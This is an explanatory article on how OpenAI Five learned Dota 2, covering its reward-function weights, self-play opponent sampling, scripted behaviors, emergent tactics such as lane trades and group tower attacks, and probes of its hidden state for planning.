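# Emergent and deliberately trained skills in OpenAI Five, and what reward shaping can and cannot teach

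## What was OpenAI Five, and how did it learn to play Dota 2?

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. The AI company OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019 by having it play against current and past copies of itself. On April 13, 2019, it became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport, winning two games in a row against the team OG. Most of what the public knows about how it worked comes from OpenAI. The company published short posts during the project and later a paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), which describes the full system and experiments on its parts.

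### The game

Valve released the video game Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five players fight on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Each base contains a large building called the ancient, and the team that destroys the enemy's ancient wins. Nothing else counts toward the result, so a team can kill more heroes and collect more gold than its opponents and still lose.

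Three paths called lanes connect the two bases. Towers guard the lanes and shoot at enemies in range, and a team normally has to destroy several of them before it can reach the ancient. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps set out from both bases at regular intervals, walk down the lanes and attack any enemy they meet. If no hero interferes, the two sides' creeps are roughly evenly matched. When heroes give their side the advantage, its creeps advance to the next enemy tower and absorb the tower's fire while the heroes attack it.

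Heroes start weak and grow during the game. Experience raises a hero's level and improves its abilities, and gold buys items. Creeps are the main source of both for most of the game. According to a guide on the gaming site PC Invasion, every opposing hero near a dying creep gains some experience, but only a hero that lands the killing blow, or "last hit", also receives gold. A player can "deny" the enemy a last hit by killing a creep on the player's own side first. Killing enemy heroes also earns gold and experience. A dead hero returns to its base after a delay, or at once if its player spends gold on a "buyback".

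Two other features of the game matter for what OpenAI Five learned. A powerful neutral monster, Roshan, waits at a fixed spot on the map, and the team that kills it gets an item that revives its holder once. Each team also sees only the area around its own units and buildings. The "fog of war" hides the rest, so players have to infer where the enemy is and what it plans.

A full game lasts about 45 minutes. Dota 2 also has a one-against-one format, where the first player to kill the opponent twice or destroy a tower wins, according to the AI news outlet Synced (2018). OpenAI Five played the full five-against-five game, but it could play only 17 of the 117 heroes then available, and OpenAI removed the items that let one player control several units at once.

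### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes its situation and takes an action, and from time to time it receives a numerical score called the reward. The agent's policy is the function that turns its observations into a choice of action. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network that assigned a probability to each available action, and the program then picked one at random according to those probabilities. The choice was random because training can only strengthen behavior that the agent has tried.

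The agent does not try to maximize the next reward alone. It tries to maximize the sum of all future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues convert it into a length of game time called the horizon, using the formula H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the time between two decisions, 0.133 seconds. A γ of about 0.9993 gives a horizon of roughly 180 seconds. A reward one horizon ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

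With a horizon of 180 seconds, a victory 40 minutes away counts for less than two millionths of its full value, so it can hardly influence what a hero does in the opening minutes. At 840 seconds, it counts for about 6%. OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training. To check whether long horizons helped, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained at 180 seconds and continued training it at several horizons. Longer horizons produced agents that beat the starting agent more often, up to horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank toward the end of that range.

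OpenAI Five was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method. The agent plays many games, and a second output of its network, the value function, estimates at each moment how much reward is still to come. PPO adjusts the network to make an action more probable in similar situations if it led to more reward than estimated, and less probable if it led to less. It also limits the size of each adjustment to keep one lucky or unlucky batch of games from ruining the policy. Once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion (20% for OpenAI Five), moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the score that training maximizes.

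Credit assignment remains hard. This is the problem of working out which earlier actions, and whose, caused a later reward. Each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, so a team makes about 100,000, but the game produces only one result, a win or a loss, at the end. By comparison, a chess game lasts around 80 moves and a game of Go around 150. OpenAI addressed the problem mainly through reward shaping, which gave the agent additional, smaller rewards for intermediate events that usually go with winning, such as gaining gold. This makes learning easier, but it also means that the agent no longer maximizes only its chance of winning.

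### Learning from copies of itself

OpenAI Five learned through self-play, in which an agent trains against current and past copies of itself. It played 80% of its training games against the latest version of its policy. Such an opponent is always about as good as the agent, and the agent soon has to defend against any trick that it uses successfully. The difficulty therefore rises without anyone designing a sequence of harder opponents.

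In self-play, an agent that only has to beat its most recent self can forget how to handle older styles of play, a known failure that OpenAI calls strategy collapse. To prevent this, the agent played the remaining 20% of games against past versions, with preference given to those that could still win. Every ten iterations, the current version joined the pool of past opponents with a score equal to the highest score there. The probability of choosing an opponent rose exponentially with its score. A past version's score fell only when it lost to the current agent, so versions that the agent could reliably beat gradually dropped out of use.

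OpenAI Five, announced in June 2018, started from random parameters and used no human replays (OpenAI, 2018). *More on Dota 2* (2017) had earlier named imitation of human play as one well-established place to start on the five-hero game, and reported that OpenAI had downloaded 5.8 million expert games. Team members who knew Dota 2 still decided which events to reward, and engineers wrote some of the agent's behavior by hand.

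### The network and its scripts

The final network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in an LSTM (long short-term memory). This type of network carries an internal state from one moment to the next, so it can retain information from earlier observations. Five copies of the network, with identical parameters, each controlled one hero. Each copy had its own internal state and an extra input that identified its hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share their vision, so the copies received almost the same observations. The heroes had no explicit channel for sending each other messages, but the final design pooled part of the processed observations across the copies.

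At each step, the network received about 16,000 numbers from the game instead of an image of the screen. These included the positions and health of the visible units and the time left before each ability was ready again. It received all this information at once, while a human has to click through menus to find some of it. Berner and colleagues acknowledge the difference but do not think it significantly biased the comparison with human players. The network then chose a main action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and a target if the action needed one. On an average step it had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible choices, depending on the hero. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the 250 or so typical of people responding to something they see.

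Several parts of the play involved no learning at all. OpenAI's engineers wrote fixed rules for

- which items each hero bought, and in what order;
- the order in which each hero improved its abilities;
- which items a hero kept ready for use and which it left in its backpack;
- the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes.

Buyback was also scripted until December 2018, when the network began controlling it. The scripts were mostly left over from the project's early days. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could have played better without them, but it reached superhuman level before anyone removed the rest. Before each match, a separate search program used the network's estimate of its chance of winning to compare line-ups and choose the heroes.

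Scripted behavior is neither emergent nor learned from reward. Heroes bought items from lists written by people, so when a hero had the right item for a fight, the agent hadn't learned to choose it. During training, the program varied these lists at random so that the agent would face opponents with unfamiliar items. It chose the substitutes using statistics from human games, which Berner and colleagues say was the only place the system used human game data.

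Scripted and learned play are harder to separate than the list suggests, because the learned part adapted to the scripted part. Until August 2018, OpenAI gave every hero its own invulnerable courier, while normal Dota 2 gives each team a single courier that the enemy can kill. The scripted couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, which led the agent to learn its style of unbroken attack, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018).

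### From one hero to five

The project began with one-against-one games. In early June 2017, OpenAI's bot beat a tester who ranked above only about 15% of players. By August 7 it was beating professionals, and on August 11 it defeated the former world champion Dendi on stage at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced the win the same day.

The five-hero agent followed in June 2018. It beat amateur teams under restrictions that left out important parts of the professional game. On August 5 it won a best-of-three match against a team of very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reported that the humans won the third game, in which the audience had deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for the agent. Later that month the agent lost both of its games at The International, to the professional team paiN Gaming and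 a group of Chinese stars.

Training of the version that beat OG began on June 30, 2018 and continued for ten months. During that time Valve changed the rules of the game, and OpenAI added items and actions and enlarged the network. Starting again after each change would have been too expensive, so the team developed ways to carry the trained parameters over to the changed network or game. They called this "surgery" and performed it more than twenty times. OpenAI (2019) reported that the agent had experienced about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by the time of the match. It won the two games against OG in 38 and 21 minutes. Over the following week, the public played 7,257 games against it, and it won 99.4% of them, counting games that the humans abandoned.

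A history this tangled makes it hard to tell what the agent's skill depended on. A habit might go back to a rule that had since disappeared, or to a setting that someone changed for a week. OpenAI therefore trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch between May and July 2019, with the final version of the game and the network in place from the first day. After two months Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It had used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computing for optimization, against about 770 for OpenAI Five at the time of the OG match. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.)

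Rerun shows that the surgeries and detours were not necessary for superhuman play, and Berner and colleagues conclude that these had left the original agent weaker than one trained from scratch could become. Rerun used about four fifths less computing, but it relied on a code base and training settings that OpenAI had worked out only during the first run, so the saving is not a measure of bad planning. Rerun also kept the same general combination of shaped reward, self-play and varied training games, so its success cannot show which of these produced which skill.

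### The TrueSkill scale

OpenAI used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to chess's Elo ratings, to compare agents without human opponents. The team assembled 83 reference agents of known strength, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and had each new version play those close to it in skill. An agent that acts at random has a rating of 0. A simple scripted bot, which can beat beginners but not amateurs, has about 105, and the version that beat OG has 254. An agent rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins roughly 80% of games, and one with twice that lead wins about 95%.

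Some cautions apply when reading these numbers:

- The ratings from the one-against-one project belong to a different scale. There a semi-professional player stood at about 70 and OpenAI's best bot at about 90. The bot was far stronger than the scripted five-hero agent at 105, which shows how little a comparison across the two scales means.
- OpenAI rated all versions of the five-hero agent on the final version of the game. Older versions had trained under older rules, so the ratings understate how good they were in their day.
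- Chance alone moves the result. Four training runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, and OpenAI could not afford to repeat most of its experiments. A difference of a point or two between two training methods is therefore weak evidence.

The experiments also cover mostly early training. A typical ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the system to measure its effect, ran for about a week with batches of data one eighth the size of Rerun's. The resulting agent might reach a rating of 150 or 175, well below a professional team. Changes that help an agent get that far may not help it improve from there to the level of OG.

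Apart from its scripted behaviors, the finished agent had many skills that it learned in training. OpenAI encouraged some of them directly, through a shaped reward for specific events. Others may have developed because the opponents, which were copies of the agent, could exploit their absence, or because OpenAI altered the training games to repeatedly put the agent in situations it would otherwise have avoided. These influences overlapped. A reward for gold favors last hits, but also winning fights, holding territory and anything else that brings in gold, including tactics that nobody at OpenAI had in mind. Which of the agent's skills came from the reward, which from the opponents, and which from the design of the training games?

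## What exactly did the reward function pay for?

OpenAI Five's reward function had 21 terms, only one of which rewarded winning. The others rewarded or penalized the heroes for events during the game, such as gaining gold, dying or destroying a tower. Berner and colleagues give the final weights. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018) gives an earlier set, which a member of the OpenAI team posted under that username on GitHub about three weeks into the training run.

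### The weights

Towers come in four tiers, numbered from the outermost to those beside the ancient. Barracks stand behind the third tier. A team that loses them faces stronger enemy creeps, and the strongest, called mega creeps, appear when its last barracks falls. Shrines restore the health and mana (the energy that abilities use) of nearby heroes. The Aegis is the item Roshan drops when killed.

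| Event | Final weight | July 2018 | Paid to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | 2.5 + 2.5 | Whole team |
| Ancient's health, full to zero | 5 | 5 | Whole team |
| Barracks | 6 | 6 | Whole team |
| Tier 3 tower | 4.5 | 4.5 | Whole team |
| Tier 2 tower | 3 | 3 | Whole team |
| Tier 1 tower, tier 4 tower or shrine | 2.25 | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Unlocking mega creeps | 4 | 4 | Whole team |
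| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | none | Whole team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | none | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 | One hero |
| Last hit | −0.16 | +0.16 | One hero |
| Deny | 0.15 | 0.2 | One hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | 0.006 | One hero |
| Each unit of gold spent without the courier | 0.0006 | none | One hero |
| Each unit of experience | 0.002 | 0.002 | One hero |
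| Own health, zero to full | 2 | 2 | One hero |
| Own mana, zero to full | 0.75 | 0.75 | One hero |
| Being in the wrong lane (training only) | −0.15 per second | −0.02 | One hero |

The building weights agree once one allows for a difference in bookkeeping. In the 2018 version, every hero held a score for each of its own team's standing buildings, equal to

weight × (1 + 2 × fraction of health left)

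and its reward was the change in score from one moment to the next. A tier 1 tower had a weight of 0.75. Its score was therefore 2.25 at full health, fell to 0.75 as the tower took damage, and dropped to 0 when the tower collapsed. Berner and colleagues give the same total and the same split, with two thirds for damage and one third for the collapse. The table shows the 2018 figures converted to totals. Victory comes to 10 in both versions if one includes the ancient's health.

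Three terms do not appear in the 2018 list. Two of them concern parts of the game that the agent did not yet play in full, because OpenAI still excluded Roshan in June 2018 and the couriers were invulnerable until August. The third gave a small reward for shopping without the courier. Spending gold did not reduce a hero's reward, since the hero kept what it had received when it gained the gold. The penalty for leaving an assigned lane probably did not grow, although the listed figures differ. If the 2018 figure of −0.02 applied at each of the agent's 7.5 decisions a second, it equals the later figure of −0.15 a second.

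The health term is the only one with a curve in it. A hero with a fraction x of its health left had a health score of

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

which the reward function multiplied by 2. Losing the first half of its health cost a hero about 0.56, and losing the second half about 1.44. Damage therefore hurt more as death came closer, and healing earned the same amounts back. A hero that went from full health to death lost 2 for the health and 1 for dying. OpenAI set this curve once and never tuned it.

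Only the ratios between the weights matter, because the training program divided all rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. Gold is a convenient unit for comparing the weights. Dying reduced a hero's reward by as much as gaining 167 gold increased it, and destroying a tier 1 tower gave each hero the same reward as gaining 375 gold.

The last column of the table shows who received each reward, which makes a considerable difference to its total size. When a team destroyed a tier 1 tower, each of its five heroes received the full 2.25, for a total of 11.25. A reward for a last hit or a deny went only to the hero responsible, but late in training a setting called team spirit split such rewards equally among the five heroes. A "whole team" reward was then worth five times as much to the team as an individual reward with the same number in the table.

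### Kills and last hits

The reward function gave killing an enemy hero a weight of −0.6. A kill brings gold and experience, and the function already rewarded both. Berner and colleagues considered that combined reward very high and used the negative weight to reduce it. The total reward for a kill remained positive, as dfarhi notes.

Suppose a single hero kills a level 9 victim with 5,000 experience. According to Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update*, a guide to the version of the game released in late 2018, the killers shared 40 experience plus 14% of the victim's, which is 740 here and worth 1.48 in reward. The gold is less certain. Gamepedia, a reference site for players, gives a formula of 99 plus 7.2 per level, which was in force shortly before a later update changed it. That makes about 164 gold, worth 0.98 in reward. The kill would then have earned roughly 2.46 without the correction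 and 1.86 with it.

The last-hit term is harder to understand. In the 2018 version it is +0.16 and adds to the reward for gold and experience. In the final version it is −0.16, and Berner and colleagues explain it the same way as the kill term: it reduces the total reward for a last hit to about 0.4.

The gold and experience values reported for melee and ranged creeps give less than that total of 0.4. Esports Tales reports that in version 7.20 a player who denied a melee creep, the most common kind, received 20% of its gold, or 7 to 8 gold, so the full bounty was 35 to 40. Valve's *Product Update* (2019) cut the average by 3 in January, which left it near 35. An undated guide on Blix.gg lists the experience as 57. At these values, a melee creep earned a reward of 0.21 for gold and 0.11 for experience, or 0.32 in all, and subtracting 0.16 leaves 0.16. A ranced creep, at about 50 gold and the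 90 experience that Blix.gg lists, comes to 0.32 after the same subtraction. Only the much rarer siege creep fits. The Dota 2 Wiki's *Siege Creep* page lists 59 to 72 gold and 88 experience, which would make 0.37 to 0.45 after the subtraction, but these are current figures and may not have applied in 2019.

The total fits better if the sign on the 0.16 was positive and "about 0.4" refers only to what the last hit itself added. Nearby heroes gain the experience anyway, so the last hit adds only the gold, which is worth 0.21 for a melee creep. Adding 0.16 gives 0.37. With a negative sign, the last hit would have added only 0.05, while a deny gave a reward of about 0.19, including its share of the gold. It would be odd for people who knew the game to value a deny at nearly four times a last hit.

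The written explanation still contradicts this, since it describes the term as a reduction. OpenAI may have changed the sign between the two versions, or one of the lists may contain an error. The published history of changes to the agent leaves out small adjustments to the reward weights, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Under either sign, the agent earned more reward for landing a last hit on an ordinary creep than for letting it die, though by very different amounts.

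### Subtracting the other team's reward

The reward function subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward before the hero received it.

Suppose team A's heroes earn an average reward of a at some moment, and team B's earn an average of b. After the other team's average is subtracted from each hero's reward, team A's five rewards add up to 5a − 5b and team B's to 5b − 5a. All ten rewards therefore add up to zero, whatever happened in the game.

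Without this subtraction, two teams could both have earned a steady reward by avoiding each other and collecting gold from creeps. Since the same policy usually controlled both sides in training, it might have settled into playing this way, with neither team trying very hard to win. With the subtraction, if every hero on both sides gains 100 gold, each receives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so a team receives a positive total reward only when it gains more than its opponent.

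The subtraction also rewards defense, which has no row in the table, so OpenAI didn't have to define what counts as defending a tower. Losing a tier 1 tower lowers each hero's reward by 2.25. If the team drives the attackers away when the tower has half its health left, each hero loses only 0.75, so the defense is worth 1.5 per hero.

Harming enemy heroes earns reward in the same way. An enemy that goes from full health to death loses 3, which lowers its team's average by 0.6. Each of the five opposing heroes therefore receives 0.6, wherever they are on the map. The killer also earns reward for gold and experience, so the −0.6 in the table is far from the whole of a kill's effect on the rewards.

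Victory in Dota 2 is zero-sum. Subtracting the opposing team's reward made the shaped reward zero-sum too, but a team could still collect more reward than its opponent and lose the game.

### Weighting by game time

The second adjustment reduced rewards as the game went on. The reward function multiplied them by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20, 0.22 after 30 and 0.10 after 45.

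A hero that struggles to kill a single creep at the start can later kill many at once, so the late game contains much more gold, experience and fighting. Berner and colleagues found that without the adjustment, training would concentrate on the later stages, where there is more reward to gain, and neglect the opening, even though a team that plays the opening badly may never recover.

Unlike the discount factor, this weighting depends only on the game clock. When a hero is about to destroy a tower at minute 30, the discount factor barely reduces the reward, but the weighting cuts it to 22% of the listed amount.

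The fall of a tier 1 tower shows both adjustments. In one hypothetical game the tower falls at minute 5, and in another it lasts until minute 30. In both, it goes from full health to destroyed within that minute.

| | Each attacking hero | Each defending hero |
|---|---|---|
| Listed reward | +2.25 | 0 |
| After subtracting the other team's average | +2.25 | −2.25 |
| If the tower falls at minute 5 (× 0.775) | +1.74 | −1.74 |
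| If the tower falls at minute 30 (× 0.216) | +0.49 | −0.49 |

The early tower is worth about 3.6 times as much as the late one. These figures exclude the gold that heroes also receive for a tower. Valve's *Product Update* (2018) implies that a tier 1 tower gave about 100 gold, since half the amount was 50. That would add 0.6 to the reward of each hero that received the gold, before the two adjustments.

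In dfarhi's 2018 description, the time weighting applies to all rewards, while in the final rule, described by Berner and colleagues, the reward for winning is exempt. Under the 2018 rule, a victory at minute 45 is worth about 1 instead of the full 10. Under the final rule it is worth about 5.5, because the 5 for winning stays whole and only the 5 for the ancient's health shrinks. A win at minute 20 is therefore worth 3.6 times as much as one at minute 45 under the 2018 rule, but only about 1.2 times as much under the final rule. Either OpenAI changed the rule during the project, or the earlier description was imprecise.

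In the table, destroying a single barracks gives a reward of 6, more than the 5 for winning the game. By minute 30, the time weighting has reduced the barracks reward to 1.3, while the reward for winning is exempt and stays at 5. The weighting therefore moved the agent's incentives closer to the real objective as the game approached its end.

### How OpenAI chose the weights

Team members who knew Dota 2 wrote the reward function at the start of the project and made only minor changes afterward, mostly when Valve released new versions of the game. Berner and colleagues judge that the original choice of what to reward "worked fairly well." In June 2018, OpenAI described the ingredients as mostly the numbers human players watch to see how they are doing: net worth, kills, deaths, assists and last hits. Assists have no term of their own in either list of reward terms, but they earn gold.

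The designers also wanted to reward behavior that leads to winning "without over-crafting the reward to our own expectations," as dfarhi puts it. The table mostly reflects this aim. It rewards gold however the agents get it, and towers regardless of when they attack or whether they do so in a group. The deny, Aegis and lane-penalty terms are more specific and directly reflect the designers' preferences. The design loosely follows potential-based shaping, a method of adding rewards without changing which policy is best, but Berner and colleagues acknowledge that its mathematical guarantee does not apply here.

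Some rewards depended on Valve's decisions. When Valve cut the average melee creep's gold by 3 in January 2019, the average reward for a last hit on one fell by 0.018 without any change to OpenAI's code. The building rewards were less sensitive to such changes because they depended on the fraction of health lost. Version 7.20 raised the health of tier 1 towers from 1,600 to 1,800, but destroying one still gave a reward of 2.25.

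Berner and colleagues do not claim that these were the best possible weights. They tested the agent without the intermediate rewards and without the lane penalty, but they report no experiments that separately varied the rewards for gold, towers or kills, or that removed the subtraction or the time weighting. Training could apparently succeed despite a fairly serious mistake in the reward. In June 2018, the agent beat good amateur teams even though a bug gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25. OpenAI later found that fixing this and several other bugs improved training.

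## Which tactics emerged from self-play without being rewarded by name?

OpenAI Five ambushed enemy heroes, traded one lane for another and attacked towers with all five heroes at once. OpenAI neither scripted these tactics nor rewarded them by name, so they count as emergent. Rewards for other things may still have favored them. Berner and colleagues write that the agent's playstyle is hard to analyze rigorously and "is likely influenced by our shaped reward function." They did not test which reward term influenced which tactic, so except where OpenAI states a cause, any link between a term and a tactic is inferred from the reward weights.

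### How self-play creates new lessons

The agent mostly plays copies of itself, so its opponents soon use any tactic that works for it, and it can gain reward by learning a counter. The original tactic then stops working, and the agent needs a new one. OpenAI calls this a "natural curriculum."

Two days before the 2017 match against Dendi, OpenAI tested a new version of its one-against-one bot and saw it lose a lot of health during the first wave of creeps. The team considered going back to an older version, but the new one otherwise played excellently, and they realized that it was baiting opponents into attacking too aggressively. The bot had to face Arteezy, one of the world's top players, that afternoon, so the team used Monday's older version for the first wave and the new one for the rest. The combination won 10–0. With further self-play, the new bot learned to counter the bait.

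This bot's reward included its health, so baiting lowered its reward at first and had to make up the loss later, which is a good reason to call the tactic emergent. But it worked against copies of the bot that shared a weakness, and OpenAI does not report it working against a human.

An even clearer case is the same bot's habit of casting its "razes," spells that damage a nearby area, from places where the opponent could not see it, which the professional player Sumail noticed. An item called the magic wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view, but not when the spell is hidden, and its owner can use the charges to heal. OpenAI's team did not know about this rule, so they could not have rewarded or scripted the behavior, but they may have encouraged it by accident. Three days before Sumail noticed the habit, the professional Pajkatt had beaten the bot with an early wand, and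 the team had then added that choice of items to the training games. Opponents with wands would have given the bot a reason to hide its spells, but OpenAI does not say when the habit first appeared.

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. Suppose that style A beats style B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays only against its latest self can move from C to B to A and back to C, beating its predecessor each time but never becoming better overall. The 20% of games against past versions guarded against this strategy collapse.

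The rule for choosing past opponents gave each version i a quality score qᵢ and selected it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Whenever the current agent beat version i, the score changed as follows:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

Here N is the number of past versions and η is a constant, 0.01.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often the agent meets each version. With 100 past versions, a defeat lowers a version's score by 0.01 if it has a 1% chance of selection, but by 0.1 if it has a 0.1% chance. The second version plays a tenth as often but loses ten times as much per defeat, so on average each score falls at a rate that depends only on the current agent's win rate against that version. If two versions start with equal scores and the agent beats one 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time, the easier opponent's score drops by 1.8 while the harder one's drops by 1. The agent then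 meets the easier opponent less than half as often as the harder one.

OpenAI could also measure progress by the spread of these probabilities. Early in training, old versions quickly became useless as opponents. Later, many more remained in use, which Berner and colleagues take as a sign that the agent was improving more slowly.

### From aimless walking to group attacks

OpenAI described how the five-hero agent's play developed in a June 2018 account. In the first training games, the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours they stayed in lanes, collected gold from creeps and fought over the middle lane. After several days they tried to steal bounty runes (pickups that give gold) from the enemy and moved heroes between lanes to gain an advantage. With further training they became good at attacking as a group of five. In Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*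 (2018), the OpenAI researcher Jonathan Raiman recalls that a new agent needed only one to two days of training to go from random play to consistently beating the staff.

The habits that appeared first are the least clearly emergent. The reward function directly rewarded gold and experience, and the training games penalized heroes for leaving the lanes OpenAI had assigned them. The reward function had no term for bounty runes, but gold from them counted like any other gold. Moving between lanes and attacking as a group came later, and these tactics are harder to explain by any single reward.

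The agent's style of play kept changing during the ten-month training run. Berner and colleagues report that it at first prioritized large group fights over building up resources. If it gained an early lead, it could win in under 20 minutes. If the enemy avoided early fights, the agent fell behind and could not recover, and the games often lasted more than 45 minutes before it lost. This roughly matches its private games against the professional team Team Secret in August 2018, when it won one in 17 minutes and lost the others in 39 and 49. Later versions still relied on group battles but avoided fights and gathered resources when behind.

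Dotabuff (2019), a statistics site for Dota 2 players, judged that by the time of the OG match, OpenAI Five had mostly arrived at the same strategies that people had developed over 15 years, such as sending one hero to the middle lane and two or three to each side lane.

### Lane trades and ambushes

Each team has a "safe lane," where the creeps meet closer to its own tower and its heroes can collect gold at less risk. The June 2018 agent repeatedly gave up its own safe lane to take control of the enemy's, which moved the fighting to the side of the map that the enemy found harder to defend. Professional teams had adopted this tactic only in the preceding few years. William "Blitz" Lee, a commentator and former professional, said he learned it from a top team after eight years of play.

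The reward weights do little to explain this trade. A tower gave the same reward in every lane, and because the reward function subtracted the other team's reward, exchanging one outer tower for another at the same moment gave neither side a net reward. The benefit had to come from what happened afterward. Random lane assignments may have helped the agent discover the tactic by putting heroes in combinations it would not have tried otherwise, but nobody tested this.

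The agent also ambushed enemies who had advanced too far in their lanes. In the OG games, Dotabuff saw its heroes start looking for these opportunities at level 3. Human teams usually keep heroes in their lanes longer, but Dotabuff suggests that moving them earlier might be better. When one of two heroes leaves a lane, the team loses little because the other collects the experience. The traveling hero creates a three-against-two fight elsewhere, and a kill usually earns more than the hero gives up by leaving. CDEC, a professional team, had played similarly in 2015 and finished second at The International.

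No reward term directly encouraged heroes to leave their lanes for ambushes. The lane penalty even discouraged it. During training, each second a hero spent outside its assigned lane subtracted as much reward as gaining 25 gold added, until the penalty ended at a random time. The resulting kills did earn reward, but the tactic itself emerged without being rewarded directly. The agent also didn't use it consistently. OpenAI listed ambushes as a strength in June 2018, but two months later Synced criticized the agent for making too few of them at The International.

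### Gold for the support heroes

Human teams divide their heroes into "cores," which get most of the gold, and "supports," which help them and often stay poor. The June 2018 agent gave its supports a lot of early gold and experience. OpenAI explains this as a tactic that made the team's damage peak sooner, so it could win fights and finish the game quickly.

The reward function may also explain this tendency. A hundred gold was worth 0.6 whether a core or a support collected it. The function had no term for how much more a core could do with the gold later, so the agent had to discover that advantage through its effect on future rewards. The team spirit setting, which determined how far heroes shared their rewards, probably strengthened the tendency early on. OpenAI raised it from 0 to 1 while training the June agent. At 0, a support that left a creep to a teammate gave up the entire reward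 for it, while at 1 the immediate reward was the same whichever hero took the gold. The time weighting also made early gold worth more than late gold for every hero.

The behavior is consistent with both these incentives and OpenAI's tactical explanation. It partly faded over time. Berner and colleagues say the agent later began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as people do, and Dotabuff found that the gap between rich and poor heroes grew during the OG games but remained much smaller than in human teams.

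### Attacking towers together

All five heroes received the reward for a tower wherever they were on the map, so a hero got no extra reward for taking part in the attack. Joining helped a hero only if it made the attack more likely to succeed or quicker. Since five heroes can take a tower that two cannot, the reward probably favored group attacks without requiring them.

OpenAI interpreted grouping up more ambitiously, as evidence that the agent was pursuing long-term goals such as control of the map, because the heroes gave up gold they could have collected in that time. The reward weights weaken this argument. An outer tower gave each hero the same reward as 375 gold, and two thirds of that arrived while the tower was still taking damage. If five heroes each gave up 200 gold to destroy a tower that a smaller group could not have taken, each had a net gain as soon as it fell, so the agent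 did not need to plan much beyond the attack itself.

The heroes coordinated these attacks without sending each other messages. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, argued on his blog that this emergent cooperation "isn't that surprising" because each network received so much information about its teammates. Its input always included their positions, health, mana and abilities. For example, if a teammate lost mana and one of its spells became unavailable, the teammate had just cast that spell.

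The agent could also cooperate with human teammates. This ability is emergent in a strong sense, because the agent had trained only alongside copies of itself. OpenAI had assumed that it would require separate training and described it as rudimentary. The evidence is an exhibition match and favorable comments from testers.

### Looking for plans inside the network

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, tested more directly whether the agent planned its attacks. They trained small networks, called decoders, to predict future events from the LSTM's hidden state, the information it carries from one moment to the next. One such event was whether a hero would help destroy a particular building. Most of the decoders did not affect the agent's own training.

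The value a decoder had to predict was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each step further back. An event 30 seconds away had a value of 0.78, and one 90 seconds away 0.47. If the event never happened, the value was 0. Because the training data came in 34-second slices, many events fell outside the slice. In those cases, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice replaced the missing outcome.

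The researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. Predictions of the team's own attacks on buildings reached peak accuracy after about 10,000 versions of the agent. Predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the last version tested, number 56,000. With later versions, the decoders also predicted correctly further in advance. The paper's abstract describes planning "minutes" ahead, but its results support 30 to 90 seconds.

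In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, and the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower. They also made mistakes, such as predicting the death of a hero who narrowly escaped.

These results show that the hidden state contained information about the future, but not that it contained a plan. If three heroes and a wave of creeps are approaching a damaged tower, anyone watching can predict an attack. The decoders also predicted attacks by the enemy, which cannot have been the agent's own plans. Raiman and colleagues do not report a comparison with a decoder that received only the current observations, which would have helped show whether the hidden state added anything to the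 visible situation. Still, during training the network learned from errors traced back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. It is notable that its hidden state contained information about events a minute away, even if some of that information came from the current situation.

### The effect of the extra couriers

OpenAI attributes the agent's constant attacks to the extra couriers that the heroes had until August 2018. In normal Dota, a badly hurt hero has to abandon an attack to recover. The extra couriers kept bringing healing items, so heroes could keep advancing toward the enemy base, and OpenAI says this led the agent to develop its "signature high-pressure playstyle." The style was emergent, but it developed in response to a rule that normal Dota does not have.

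OpenAI switched to a single courier six days before The International. Synced reports that the change made the agent weaker. OpenAI had expected a temporary drop. It attributed its two defeats at the tournament to too little training, bugs and the remaining scripts, rather than to the courier change.

If the style had depended entirely on the couriers, it should have disappeared with them. The lengths of the major games that Berner and colleagues list suggest that it did not:

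| Period | Couriers per team | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 9, 2018 | Five, invulnerable | 7, in 15 to 32 minutes | 3, in 36 to 49 minutes |
| August 22–23, 2018 | One | None | 2, in 46 and 52 minutes |
| October 2018 | One | 3, in 32, 48 and 49 minutes | None |
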